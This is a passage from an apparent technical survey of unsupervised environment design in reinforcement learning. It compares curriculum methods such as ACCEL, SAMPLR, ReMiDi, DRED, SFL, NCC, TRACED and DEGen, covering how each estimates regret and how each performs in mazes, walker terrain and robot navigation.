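Robust PLR relies on the random program to produce useful tasks, which may take a very long time in a large space of tasks. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After the agent trains on a task from the buffer, ACCEL makes a slightly altered copy. The agent plays the copy without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the copy to the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough.

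In the mazes, ACCEL began with empty rooms, and each edit added or removed a few walls or moved the goal. In the two-legged walker simulation that POET had used, it began with nearly flat ground, and each edit changed one terrain setting slightly, for example stump height by 0.2. The method assumes that small changes to a task change its regret only a little, so tasks similar to a useful one are often useful too. The edits accumulate over generations. In one line of descent, agents from four stages of training could all solve the 27th-generation maze, but only the two most experienced did well on the 63rd.

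Unlike POET, ACCEL trains a single agent for all its tasks and uses estimated regret instead of hand-set limits on returns. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested it on 12 mazes and six kinds of walker terrain, where the agent needs a return of about 300 for the terrain to count as solved.

| Training method | Mean success rate, mazes | Mean return, walker |
|---|---|---|
| Generator rewarded for low returns | 5% | −6.3 |
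| PAIRED | 39% | −2.9 |
| Random tasks | 62% | 61.1 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 102.5 |
| ACCEL, starting from random tasks | 88% | 140.9 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple tasks | 90% | 202.8 |

Starting simple made little difference in the mazes but mattered a great deal for the walker, probably because most random terrain is too hard for an untrained walker. Many walkers trained on random terrain may have learned to stand still to avoid falling, as some did in the POET experiments. On the hardest standard course, ACCEL's agents averaged 236, while an agent trained on that course alone for a billion steps reached 239.

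Random edits worked best. In a shorter maze experiment, agents succeeded 79% of the time with random edits, 74% when a trained network chose edits to maximise positive value loss, and 58% when extra random mazes replaced the edits. This fits earlier results with trained generators.

ACCEL's agents also succeeded in 53% of attempts on mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, compared with 25% for robust PLR, after training on mazes of 15 × 15 tiles. At 101 × 101 tiles, the success rates fell to 8% and 4%. As with replay, the advantage on ordinary test mazes shrank in the reimplementation by Coward and colleagues, where ACCEL reached 72% and training on random mazes reached 69%.

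People designed most of these test tasks by hand or wrote programs to generate them. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) object in *No Regrets* that this choice of tasks is arbitrary and doesn't test the main claim, that agents are robust on the worst solvable tasks. High success on a labyrinth shows that an agent can transfer to that labyrinth, but measuring its maximum regret would require searching the whole space of tasks for those on which it does worst.

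In one ACCEL experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues tested each agent on 1,000 random terrains that met POET's definition of extremely challenging, with high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. ACCEL's agents crossed 12% of them, and robust PLR's crossed 1%. The same ACCEL agents had succeeded 65% of the time on the hardest standard course. Some of the random terrains may have been impossible, so the 88% failure rate is not a direct measure of regret.

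## When minimising the largest regret gives the wrong policy, 2022 to 2024

Replay and editing methods rely on rough estimates of regret. But even with exact regret values, minimax regret can select a policy the designer does not want, mainly when the agent cannot see something that affects which action is best.

### A hidden prize

Suppose a program hides a prize on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1. The agent guesses once and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each position is a separate task, but the two tasks look the same to the agent.

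| | Score, prize on left | Score, prize on right | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess left | 1 | 0 | **0.9** | 1 |
| Guess each side half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

An agent that guesses left with probability x has a regret of 1 − x when the prize is on the left and x when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at x = ½, so the minimax regret policy is to guess each side half the time. If the figure of 0.9 is reliable, this policy averages 0.4 less per episode than the best one. If someone might move the prize, the policy has some value, because it averages 0.5 wherever the prize is.

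The problem is that regret is measured against the best achievable return. That return is 1 on both tasks, but only an agent that already knew where the prize was could earn it every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide average regret over a task distribution into the shortfall from the best policy for that distribution and the irreducible regret that even that policy has.

With the true probabilities, the best policy always guesses left, and the irreducible regret is 0.1. Guessing each side half the time gives an average regret of 0.5, of which 0.4 is shortfall. If a generator puts the prize on each side half the time, no policy can average a reward above 0.5, so the irreducible regret rises to 0.5. A generator that maximises regret therefore settles on the probabilities that make the prize hardest to guess, and the agent learns to act as if they were the true ones.

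### SAMPLR: keeping the true probabilities

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. In its example, a car learns to drive on roads with black ice, which the driver cannot see. If ice is common in training but rare in reality, the car may learn to drive too slowly on dry roads.

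Their solution treats two kinds of environment parameter differently. The agent can see the shape of the road and adapt to it, so a generator can choose the shape freely. Ice is an aleatoric parameter, meaning the agent stays uncertain about it no matter how much experience it gets. Decisions that depend on ice should therefore use its true probability.

The simplest way to ensure this is to draw the hidden features from their true distribution and let the generator choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It solves the prize example, because the prize would be on the left in 90% of training episodes. But a car trained this way would get little practice on ice.

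Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), extends robust PLR so that the agent can practise on unusual tasks without learning the wrong probabilities. It uses a second copy of the simulator. At each step of a replayed task:

1. The second simulator copies the current state of the first.
2. The program updates the true probabilities of the hidden features, using what has happened in the episode so far. It then draws new values for the features that the agent has not yet reached.
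3. The agent acts, and learns from the reward and next state that the second simulator produces.
4. The episode continues in the first simulator, with the original hidden features.

In the driving experiment, the proportion of icy road tiles varied between tracks and averaged about 6%. If 4 of the first 10 tiles were icy, the expected proportion for the rest of the track would rise to about 19%, and the second simulator would place ice at that rate.

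Jiang and colleagues prove that, if training comes within ε of equilibrium, no policy can beat the agent's by more than ε on any task that occurs in reality, however rare. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees this only on average. They score each decision by the true probabilities, given what the agent has observed. In the prize example, always guessing left therefore has no shortfall, even when the prize is on the right.

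### Fruit and black ice

In the first experiment, agents had to pass through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of tasks and earned a reward of 3, while the banana was correct in the rest and earned 10. Always choosing the banana would average 3.0, and always choosing the apple 2.1.

Agents trained on random tasks levelled off at a return of about 1.0, and robust PLR did worse. Naive grounding let robust PLR add rooms gradually while keeping the apple correct 70% of the time. Agents trained this way learned to choose the banana whenever they solved a task. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here because the correct fruit affects only the final reward.

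The minimax regret objective explains only a small part of robust PLR's failure. If we ignore the difficulty of reaching the fruit, the exact minimax regret policy eats the banana 10 times out of 13 and averages about 2.8, close to the best possible 3.0. In practice, robust PLR's share of apple tasks varied widely during training, so the better choice kept changing before the agent could settle on either. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) treats such shifts as a general complication of adaptive task selection, because the agent's changing policy already alters the data it learns from.

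The second experiment used the car-racing simulator with invisible ice. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 5 million steps and tested them on Formula 1 tracks.

| Icy tiles in test | Random tracks | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | **618** | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | **393** |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | **195** |
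| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | **−1** |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | **−111** |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under realistic conditions and beat every other method by a statistically significant margin at 40% ice and above. No method produced agents that drove well at 60% ice or more. Robust PLR came last in every row because it trained agents on less ice than the other methods did, not because it made them too cautious. It probably chose less ice because cars can earn higher returns on dry tracks, which leaves more room for regret.

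### When training stops improving the agent

Irreducible regret can also keep a generator from building tasks on which the agent could still improve. Suppose the generator in the prize example can also build mazes, on which the agent has a regret of 0.3 that more practice could reduce to zero. The hidden-prize tasks have a regret of 0.5 that no policy can reduce, so the generator keeps building those instead. The agent's maximum regret is already as low as possible, and learning to solve more mazes would not change it.

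Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. They propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which chooses among the policies that minimax regret treats as equally good. It works in rounds:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game, and set aside every task that the generator builds with nonzero probability.
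2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those tasks.
3. Solve a new game in which the generator chooses among the remaining tasks and the agent can change only the behaviour that is not yet fixed.
4. Set aside the tasks chosen in this new game as well, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no tasks remain.

In the example, the first round produces an agent that guesses evenly. The second round can reduce regret on the mazes from 0.3 to zero if they look different from the hidden-prize tasks. But if a maze starts with the same view as those tasks, the agent still has to turn left half the time, even if left is a dead end.

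Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each game reaches equilibrium, every round's policy is still a minimax regret policy, its regret on the tasks already set aside does not change, and its largest regret on the other tasks never increases. The last result holds because the agent could always keep its previous policy.

They also prove that, after any history that can arise under the final policy, the policy is optimal for some beliefs about the current task, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. But these beliefs come from the generators' choices, not from real frequencies, so the agent still guesses evenly in the prize example, even though the prize is on the left 90% of the time.

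### Why the earlier behaviour has to stay fixed

Minimising the largest regret separately after every observation can make the overall result much worse. Beukman and colleagues give an example in which an agent is in one of two tasks, A or B, and sees a signal that correctly identifies its task 99% of the time. The agent then bets $100 on which task it is in.

If the agent follows the signal, it gains an average of $98 on either task. An agent that knew the task would gain $100, so the regret is $2. Now suppose the agent applies minimax regret only after seeing the signal. Both tasks are still possible, and the rule doesn't use their probabilities, so the agent bets on each half the time. Its average gain is $0, and its regret over the whole game is $100. The agent avoids this problem if it changes its behaviour only in situations that could not arise in earlier rounds.

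### ReMiDi and its results

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is the training algorithm for this objective. Beukman and colleagues' practical version uses one agent and several buffers of tasks:

1. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of updates.
2. It starts a new buffer. For each new random task, it repeats the agent's actions on every task in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If they match completely on any of those tasks, it rejects the new one.
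3. It trains the agent on the new buffer, but only on the parts of each episode that the agent can distinguish from earlier tasks.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of buffers (four in the maze experiments).

In one experiment, half of the random tasks were T-shaped mazes with an invisible goal at one end, where a correct turn earned 1 and a wrong turn −1. Because the agent could only guess which way to turn, its regret on these mazes was 1 at best, while regret on an ordinary maze could not exceed 0.9. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did badly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi stopped using T-mazes after the first buffer and solved more of the test mazes. Estimation error cannot explain the result, because the researchers calculated regret from the shortest route.

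In one game, an agent must choose the correct lever out of 64, and it sometimes sees which one is correct. When the answer is visible, the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When it is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10, and the agent can only guess, which gives a regret of about 19.7. Regret with a visible answer cannot exceed 2, so an agent can ignore every visible answer and still meet the minimax regret objective. Robust PLR's agents chose more or less at random even when they could see the answer. ReMiDi's agents chose correctly every time the answer was visible and did no worse than Robust PLR's when it was hidden.

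In an experiment with simulated robots, the generator could choose between walking tasks and tasks with a hidden correct action and a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. ReMiDi's agents averaged returns of 257, 321, 193 and 344 when walking with four different bodies, while robust PLR's agents averaged −50, −19, 67 and 126.

Beukman and colleagues designed all these experiments to include irreducible regret, which they say had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well on every task. Errors in estimating regret can also stop a generator from repeatedly choosing tasks whose regret cannot be reduced. The researchers expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments become more complex.

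### DRED: staying close to real tasks

Garcin and colleagues object to the assumption, made so far, that every task the generator can build is worth learning. They argue that the tasks of interest are often a small, highly structured part of what a simulator can produce. To test this, they designed grid mazes in which moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it. An agent that sees only its surroundings should therefore head for moss. The same simulator can build mazes with the opposite pattern, where heading for moss would lead the agent away from the goal.

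The DRED method starts from a sample of real tasks, 512 in this experiment. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each task into a short code and rebuild the task from that code. To make a new task, DRED blends the codes of two real ones and decodes the result. It keeps the new task only if the agent solves it at least once and the error in the agent's value estimates is large enough. Training begins with the real tasks alone and gradually draws more from the whole buffer of real and generated tasks.

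The next table shows success rates over five training runs. The edge cases have less moss, and some also have more lava. The large mazes have nine times the area of the training mazes.

| Training method | Starting tasks | New tasks of the same kind | Edge cases | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 100% | **95%** | **87%** | **46%** |
| DRED with random edits instead of the autoencoder | 98% | 89% | 80% | 34% |
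| PLR on the starting tasks | 100% | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| Uniform sampling of the starting tasks | 99% | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| ACCEL, beginning with the starting tasks | 66% | 57% | 41% | 13% |
| Random tasks | 48% | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| ACCEL | 34% | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| Robust PLR | 28% | 29% | 19% | 2% |

ACCEL's agents had instead learned the tasks that ACCEL chose, where their average return was 0.66 higher than on the 512 starting tasks. The usual generalisation gap, between the starting tasks and new ones of the same kind, was close to zero because the agents did about equally badly on both.

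Much of DRED's advantage seems to come from how it mixes real and generated tasks. The version with random edits differs from ACCEL with the starting tasks only by limiting edited tasks early in training, yet it succeeded on 89% of new tasks, compared with 57% for that version of ACCEL. The autoencoder raised DRED's success rate to 95%. The test also suits DRED, since ordinary ACCEL and robust PLR were given no information about which kind of maze mattered. These results would be less relevant to a designer who wants an agent that copes with every maze the simulator can build.

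*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from Garcin's research group, raises another objection to minimax regret. In its example, blue tiles lead to the goal in every maze, but one training maze also has a shortcut. An agent that memorises the best route through each training maze has zero regret on all of them. An agent that follows the blue tiles has some regret on the maze with the shortcut, but can solve new mazes. Minimax regret over the training mazes therefore selects the memorising agent. The problem is real but not specific to regret, because the memorising agent also has the higher average return on those mazes.

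*Grounded Curriculum Learning* (2024) applies an idea like DRED's to robotics. It ties generated tasks to real-world data, and its generator also uses earlier tasks and the robot's current performance.

### What the designer has to know

SAMPLR requires the most knowledge. The designer has to identify the hidden features that affect the best decision, know their true probabilities, and have a simulator that can restart from any state. The generator must also keep producing every setting that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that a generator stuck on tasks with irreducible regret breaks this condition.

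Jiang and colleagues argue that designers often know the probabilities from data or from the rules of a game, and can otherwise estimate them from samples. According to the blog post, it is rarely practical to identify the features and know their distribution. In the moss mazes, for example, the relevant feature is the relationship between moss and distance from the goal, and the simulator has no separate setting for it. A wrong probability can also reduce the agent's reward. If the designer believes the prize is on the left 90% of the time but the true figure is 40%, SAMPLR's agent will always guess left and average 0.4, less than it would get by guessing left and right equally often.

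ReMiDi doesn't need probabilities, but it has to determine whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier task. This is straightforward in a deterministic simulator, but if events are random, the designer has to fix the random seed as part of each task or train a model to estimate how likely each sequence is. The full procedure could need as many rounds as there are tasks, so a practical run with a few buffers may stop while other kinds of irreducible regret still dominate.

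DRED needs a representative sample of tasks that the simulator can load, but no explicit probabilities. In the prize example, about 461 of 512 sampled tasks would have the prize on the left, and the generator would roughly reproduce that proportion. Replay could still change it, because DRED replays tasks with large prediction errors more often. An agent that always guesses left and correctly expects a reward of 0.9 has an error of 0.1 when the prize is on the left and 0.9 when it is on the right, so it would see the prize on the right more than 10% of the time.

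## How well training methods estimate regret, 2024 to 2026

Replay methods such as PLR and ACCEL estimate regret with positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), because nobody can calculate exact regret in most environments. In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues tested these scores and found that they did not follow regret closely enough, although researchers had mostly assumed that they did.

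### What the usual scores measure

Their main environment, JaxNav, simulates a robot that has to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses obstacles with a laser scanner and sets its forward and turning speeds. The maps measure 11 × 11 metres, and walls can fill up to 60% of the space.

Rutherford and colleagues ran their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random maps. They collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, then ran the agent on each map again and calculated the scores.

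Return in JaxNav depends mostly on reaching the goal, so regret on a solvable map is high when the agent usually fails. A good estimate of regret should therefore fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. PVL tended to be a little higher on maps the agent solved some of the time, but it varied so much that many maps the agent had mastered scored just as high. The researchers suspect the cause is the agent's value estimates, because the robot sees too little of the map to predict its return accurately.

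They also examined the tasks each method kept in its buffer. The next table shows averages over training. In it, p is the agent's success rate on a task, and learnability is p(1−p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The last row is their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL).

| Method | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
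| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| SFL | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

Agents trained with the older methods spent much of their practice on tasks they had already mastered. Replaying only the highest-scoring tasks in the buffer would not have helped, because learnability was also very low among the top 50.

### Why p(1−p) measures expected improvement

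The agent needs some successes to learn from, and p is the chance of getting one. It also needs room to improve, which is 1−p. The product p(1−p) is a rough measure of how much the agent can expect to gain from practising the task.

A small example makes this more exact. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of choosing correctly:

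p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The expected return is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1−p). An average training step therefore changes θ by the step size times p(1−p). This factor is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Real networks have many parameters, and success on one task affects others. Tzannetos and colleagues proposed the measure in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) and derived it for two simple kinds of learner.

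If every return is 1 or 0 and the agent solves a solvable task with probability p, its regret on that task is 1−p, and learnability is regret multiplied by p. The two differ most on solvable tasks that the agent never solves, where regret is 1 and learnability is 0. Impossible tasks also have learnability 0, so the method works without information about which tasks are solvable.

### Sampling For Learnability

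SFL measures p directly instead of relying on the agent's predictions. With its default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. Generate 5,000 random tasks, and run the current policy for 2,000 steps on each without updating it.
2. Calculate p(1−p) for each task, and keep the 1,000 tasks with the highest values.
3. Train for 50 updates on batches of 256 tasks, half of them drawn evenly from the kept tasks and half generated at random.

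In the navigation experiments, SFL kept only the top 100 tasks and trained on no others.

The extra runs add little time in a fast simulator, because thousands can happen in parallel and none requires a gradient calculation. In grid mazes, they took about 2 seconds of a 38-second training cycle. A full training run in single-robot navigation took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR. The extra runs can add much more time in other environments. When Monette and colleagues ran SFL in XLand-MiniGrid, the grid version of XLand, it took more than nine hours, compared with less than three for PLR.

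### Testing agents on their own worst tasks

Earlier papers mostly reported average success on a few hand-designed tasks. Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test based on CVaR:

1. Generate 10,000 random tasks and make sure that all of them are solvable.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each.
3. Find the α% of tasks on which it succeeded least often.
4. Run it again on those tasks alone, and report the average success rate from this second run.

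The second run removes selection bias. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, bad luck will still make some tasks look hard after ten episodes. On the 1% of tasks that look worst, the agent will have succeeded only about 58% of the time. A second run on those tasks would give a figure close to 90%.

Each agent is scored on the tasks it does worst on, so two agents with the same average can score very differently. Because every task is solvable and each episode ends in success or failure, a low score also means high regret on those tasks.

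### Results in four domains

In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 maps. SFL's agents did better on their worst maps over a wide range of α. They kept a clear advantage when the researchers halved the maximum amount of wall, probably because steering is difficult even on fairly open maps.

In the second domain, four robots shared a map. The older replay methods did not beat training on random maps, while SFL beat all of these methods on hand-designed maps and on 100 random ones.

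In grid mazes with up to 60 walls, most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed set, but SFL did significantly better on the CVaR test. With at most 30 walls, the methods also did about equally well on the CVaR test. In XLand-MiniGrid, SFL beat PLR and random training on both average return and the worst tasks, using the same computing time as PLR.

### Separating the objective from its estimates

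Regret-based training could perform poorly because regret is the wrong objective or because the scores estimate it badly. Rutherford and colleagues tested these explanations in single-robot navigation. They ran SFL's procedure with 1−p as the score and generated only solvable maps, which makes the score close to exact regret. The resulting agents matched SFL's in the CVaR test and on hand-designed maps, and no other method's agents did. The problem here was therefore the usual estimates of regret rather than the objective.

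The experiment depended on leaving out impossible maps. When the researchers included them, the same score performed badly because it gave them top priority. The navigation reward may also have helped, because it includes a small reward for moving towards the goal. An agent can therefore learn something from a map it has never finished, unlike in a maze where it is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

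Replacing MaxMC with learnability, p(1−p), in PLR and ACCEL improved results. Using PVL instead of learnability in SFL made results worse. The researchers also tried a score that approximates regret but is 0 for tasks the agent never solves. It did about as well as learnability in navigation but did poorly in XLand-MiniGrid, so the case for regret as a guide to training is weaker there. Treating all tasks with some successes and some failures as equally good did worse than learnability, but still beat the older methods in both domains.

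### A version of the game that provably converges

Better regret values would not ensure that training reaches the equilibrium on which the guarantee depends. The method of Monette and colleagues, called NCC (for nonconvex-concave optimisation), addresses this by adjusting the probability yᵢ of each task in a finite list. With regret as the score, the agent minimises and the task probabilities maximise:

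Σᵢ yᵢ regret(π, i) + w H(y)

Here H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy, which is highest when all tasks are equally likely, and w is its weight. The entropy term makes the best choice of y unique, with yᵢ proportional to exp(regret(π, i) / w), and makes it change smoothly with the policy. Without the term, the best y would put all the probability on the task with the highest regret, and a tiny change in the policy could move it all to another task. In the maze experiments with exact regret, w was 0.032, so a task with 0.1 more regret than another would get about 23 times its probability. The convergence proof relies on the task probabilities staying close to this best choice, which they can do if they change much faster than the policy.

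The entropy term also changes the objective. A policy that minimised the new objective perfectly could still have a maximum regret up to w log N above the minimax value, where N is the number of tasks. For the 4,000 tasks in the maze experiments, this bound is about 0.27, which is large when returns run from 0 to 1.

The proof requires a fixed list of tasks and a simple gradient method. Every action and every task must also have at least some minimum probability of being chosen. The proof guarantees only that small changes would hardly improve the best policy reached during training, which may not be the final one. In practice, Monette and colleagues often replaced low-scoring tasks during training and used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their project page states that this version is not provably convergent. A version that followed the theory was still competitive in mazes.

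Exact regret was available in only one of the three environments, the mazes. There, agents trained using NCC with exact regret strongly outperformed all the others in the CVaR test, including those trained using SFL or NCC with learnability. This is further evidence for the regret objective. But using exact regret in PLR brought no improvement over MaxMC, so the way a method turns scores into training probabilities seems to matter as well as the accuracy of its regret estimate.

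Results in the other environments favoured learnability. NCC clearly beat earlier methods in XLand-MiniGrid, but only when it used learnability as its score. The third environment, Craftax, is a survival game with many possible returns, so p(1−p) doesn't apply. Monette and colleagues replaced it with

score(i) = σᵢ · N(μᵢ | μ, σ²)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on task i. The second factor is a bell curve centred on the average over all tasks, which lowers the score of tasks that are much easier or harder than average. NCC with this score beat PLR with MaxMC. SFL with the same score did about equally well, so the convergence framework itself may not have contributed much to the gain. Because learnability is not the negative of the agent's objective, the convergence proof does not apply to either of these results.

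### Transition errors and transfer between tasks

*TRACED* keeps PVL but adds a second term. A separate recurrent network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, given its current observation and action, and the new estimate is:

estimated regret = PVL + a × average prediction error

The weight a was 1 in mazes and 1.5 for the two-legged walker. The argument is that regret depends partly on future states, and PVL leaves out errors in predicting them.

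The paper's proof that the extra term reduces the worst-case error of the estimate has a gap. It shows that the prediction error is an upper bound on the missing part of regret, then treats that bound as equal to the missing part. If nothing is missing on some task, adding the term makes the estimate worse. The agent also never uses the prediction network to choose actions, so the network may be wrong about tasks that the agent handles well. The term may help mainly by favouring unfamiliar tasks. The paper lists as a limitation that the prediction error can stay high however long training continues if events are random.

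*TRACED* also estimates how much training on one task helps with others, which it calls co-learnability. It averages the drop in estimated regret, from before the update to after it, over the tasks replayed at the next step. For example, if the estimates for three tasks go from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the co-learnability is about 0.07. The estimate is rough because every task in the same training batch gets the same value. It still carries some information, since values for the same tasks at consecutive steps had a correlation of 0.40.

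The method otherwise follows ACCEL and adds co-learnability to the estimated regret when it ranks tasks. The next table shows what each part contributed after 10,000 policy updates.

| Method | Mean success rate, 12 mazes | Mean return, 6 walker terrains |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 49% | 50 |
| ACCEL with co-learnability | 40% | 62 |
| ACCEL with prediction error | 65% | 78 |
| Both (*TRACED*) | 70% | 90 |

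Most of the gain came from the prediction error, and co-learnability on its own made results worse in mazes. In the main maze comparison, with ten runs per method, *TRACED* reached a success rate of 66% after 10,000 updates, against 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL had reached 60% and robust PLR 65%. The paper gives no figure for *TRACED* at 20,000 updates, because success rates in a longer run fluctuated after peaking. The comparison is therefore good evidence that *TRACED* learns faster, but not that it produces a better final agent.

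### Maximised negative advantage and DEGen

Mead and colleagues developed a score for episodes that go worse than the agent expected, which PVL leaves out. They start from a lower bound on the best achievable return. If the environment is deterministic and the value estimates V are correct, some policy could follow the agent's path up to any step and then continue as the agent normally would. The best achievable return is therefore at least the maximum, over all steps, of the discounted rewards collected so far plus the discounted V at that step.

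Maximised negative advantage, or MNA, compares this highest value with what followed. For a starting step t and a look-ahead of n steps, define

F(t, n) = rewards from step t to step t+n−1, plus V at step t+n

with later terms discounted. The estimated regret is the largest of F(t, 0), …, F(t, n), minus F(t, n). MNA averages this over look-aheads, with longer ones counting less, and over all starting steps. Overestimates of V could give impossible tasks high scores, so MNA sets the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the task.

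Suppose an agent has a value estimate of 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.8 at a junction. It takes a wrong turn, the estimate drops to 0.1, and the episode ends with no reward. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, PVL is 0, because the later drops in the estimate outweigh the early rise. MNA is about 0.20 if the agent has solved this maze before.

Mead and colleagues tested the score in ordinary mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes with a key and door, the agent can reach the goal without the key. All eight test mazes required the key, so a method had to find the rare training mazes that taught the agent to use it. DEGen, their trained generator, builds each part of a maze just before the agent sees it.

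| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 76% | 52% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first, with MNA | 34% | 8% |
| DEGen with MNA | **96%** | **93%** |

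In the key mazes, PLR did much worse than random training when it used the older scores, but much better when it used MNA. SFL came well behind the replay methods that used MNA, perhaps because learnability depends only on how episodes end. DEGen also needed MNA. With PVL or MaxMC, its agents at best matched agents trained on random mazes, and generally did worse.

DEGen's advantage over replay depended on the size of the training mazes. At 17 × 17 tiles, DEGen solved 78% of the key mazes and PLR with MNA solved 77%. At 21 × 21 tiles, DEGen solved 80%, PLR 43% and ACCEL 31%. For the same number of agent updates, DEGen took about 26 hours per run and the replay methods took 6 or 7. For small mazes, it might be better to choose replay and use the time saved for more training.

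In Sokoban, however, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places, ACCEL solved 51% of test puzzles with MaxMC and only 21% with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be better when most solvable random tasks are already hard, because there is less need for a score that picks out the hard ones.

### Which studies test the worst tail

These papers measure robustness differently, so their results do not give a single ranking of methods.

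| Study | Average performance on | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford and colleagues | Hand-designed and random tasks | CVaR test in single-robot navigation, mazes and XLand-MiniGrid |
| Monette and colleagues | Held-out tasks in three environments | CVaR test in all three |
| *TRACED* | 12 kinds of maze and 6 walker terrains | CVaR test in multi-robot navigation only |
| Mead and colleagues | 8 hand-designed mazes of each kind and 20 Sokoban puzzles | Not tested |

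In its one test of the worst tail, *TRACED* beat robust PLR at every value of α and did about as well as SFL. The test used three runs, each about a fifth as long as those in the original SFL experiment. MNA and DEGen did better in average success on hand-designed tasks, but it is unknown whether they also do better on the worst tail.

The CVaR test also gives little weight to rare failures, which hand-designed tasks can reveal. Suppose one in a thousand random mazes requires the key. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them, so an agent that failed every one but solved all the others would still score about 90% on its worst 1%. The same agent would score near 0 on a hand-designed test set like Mead and colleagues'. Neither approach finds the agent's maximum regret, which would require searching the whole space of tasks.

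### Where learnability gives the wrong priority

The formula p(1−p) requires each attempt to either succeed or fail, and it is reliable only if the environment is deterministic. If a coin toss in the environment decides whether the agent succeeds, the success rate p stays at 0.5 and the task keeps the maximum score, although the agent has nothing to learn. Monette and colleagues' version handles graded returns, but it also assumes a deterministic environment.

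Learnability works better when the task is fixed but the agent can't see an important part of it. In the earlier example, a prize is on the left in 90% of tasks and on the right in the rest. If the agent guesses left with probability x, its success rate is x on one kind of task and 1−x on the other, so both have learnability x(1−x). Apart from sampling noise, SFL would therefore keep the two kinds in their true proportions, and the agent would learn to guess left. Once the agent always guessed left, both scores would be 0 and SFL would move on to other tasks. A generator that maximises exact regret would keep choosing these tasks, which is the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues described.

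Tasks that the agent never solves are a harder problem, because SFL gives them no weight even if they are solvable and important. Estimating the success rate p from a few episodes makes this worse. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 82% of the time, and those results can't distinguish the task from an impossible one. SFL can reach such tasks only if practice on easier ones raises the agent's success rate on them.

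In Mead and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, this seldom happened. Most random puzzles were impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle unsolvable, and SFL's agents solved only 2% of the test set. PLR with MaxMC also gives no priority to puzzles the agent has never solved, yet its agents solved 36%, so the lack of priority cannot fully explain SFL's low score.

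## What low regret implies about learned goals and world models, 2024 to 2025

PLR, ACCEL and the methods that followed them are designed to produce an agent with low regret. Several theorems from 2024 and 2025 assume that an agent already has low regret on a wide range of tasks, and derive what it must have learned about its environment or which goals it could still be pursuing.

### Causal models from robust agents

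A causal model has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and specifies the probability of each variable's value given the values of its direct causes. Data collected without intervening are often not enough to build one. If a disease and a symptom tend to occur together, the same data fit both a model in which the disease causes the symptom and one in which the symptom causes the disease. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes, for example by suppressing the symptom with a drug.

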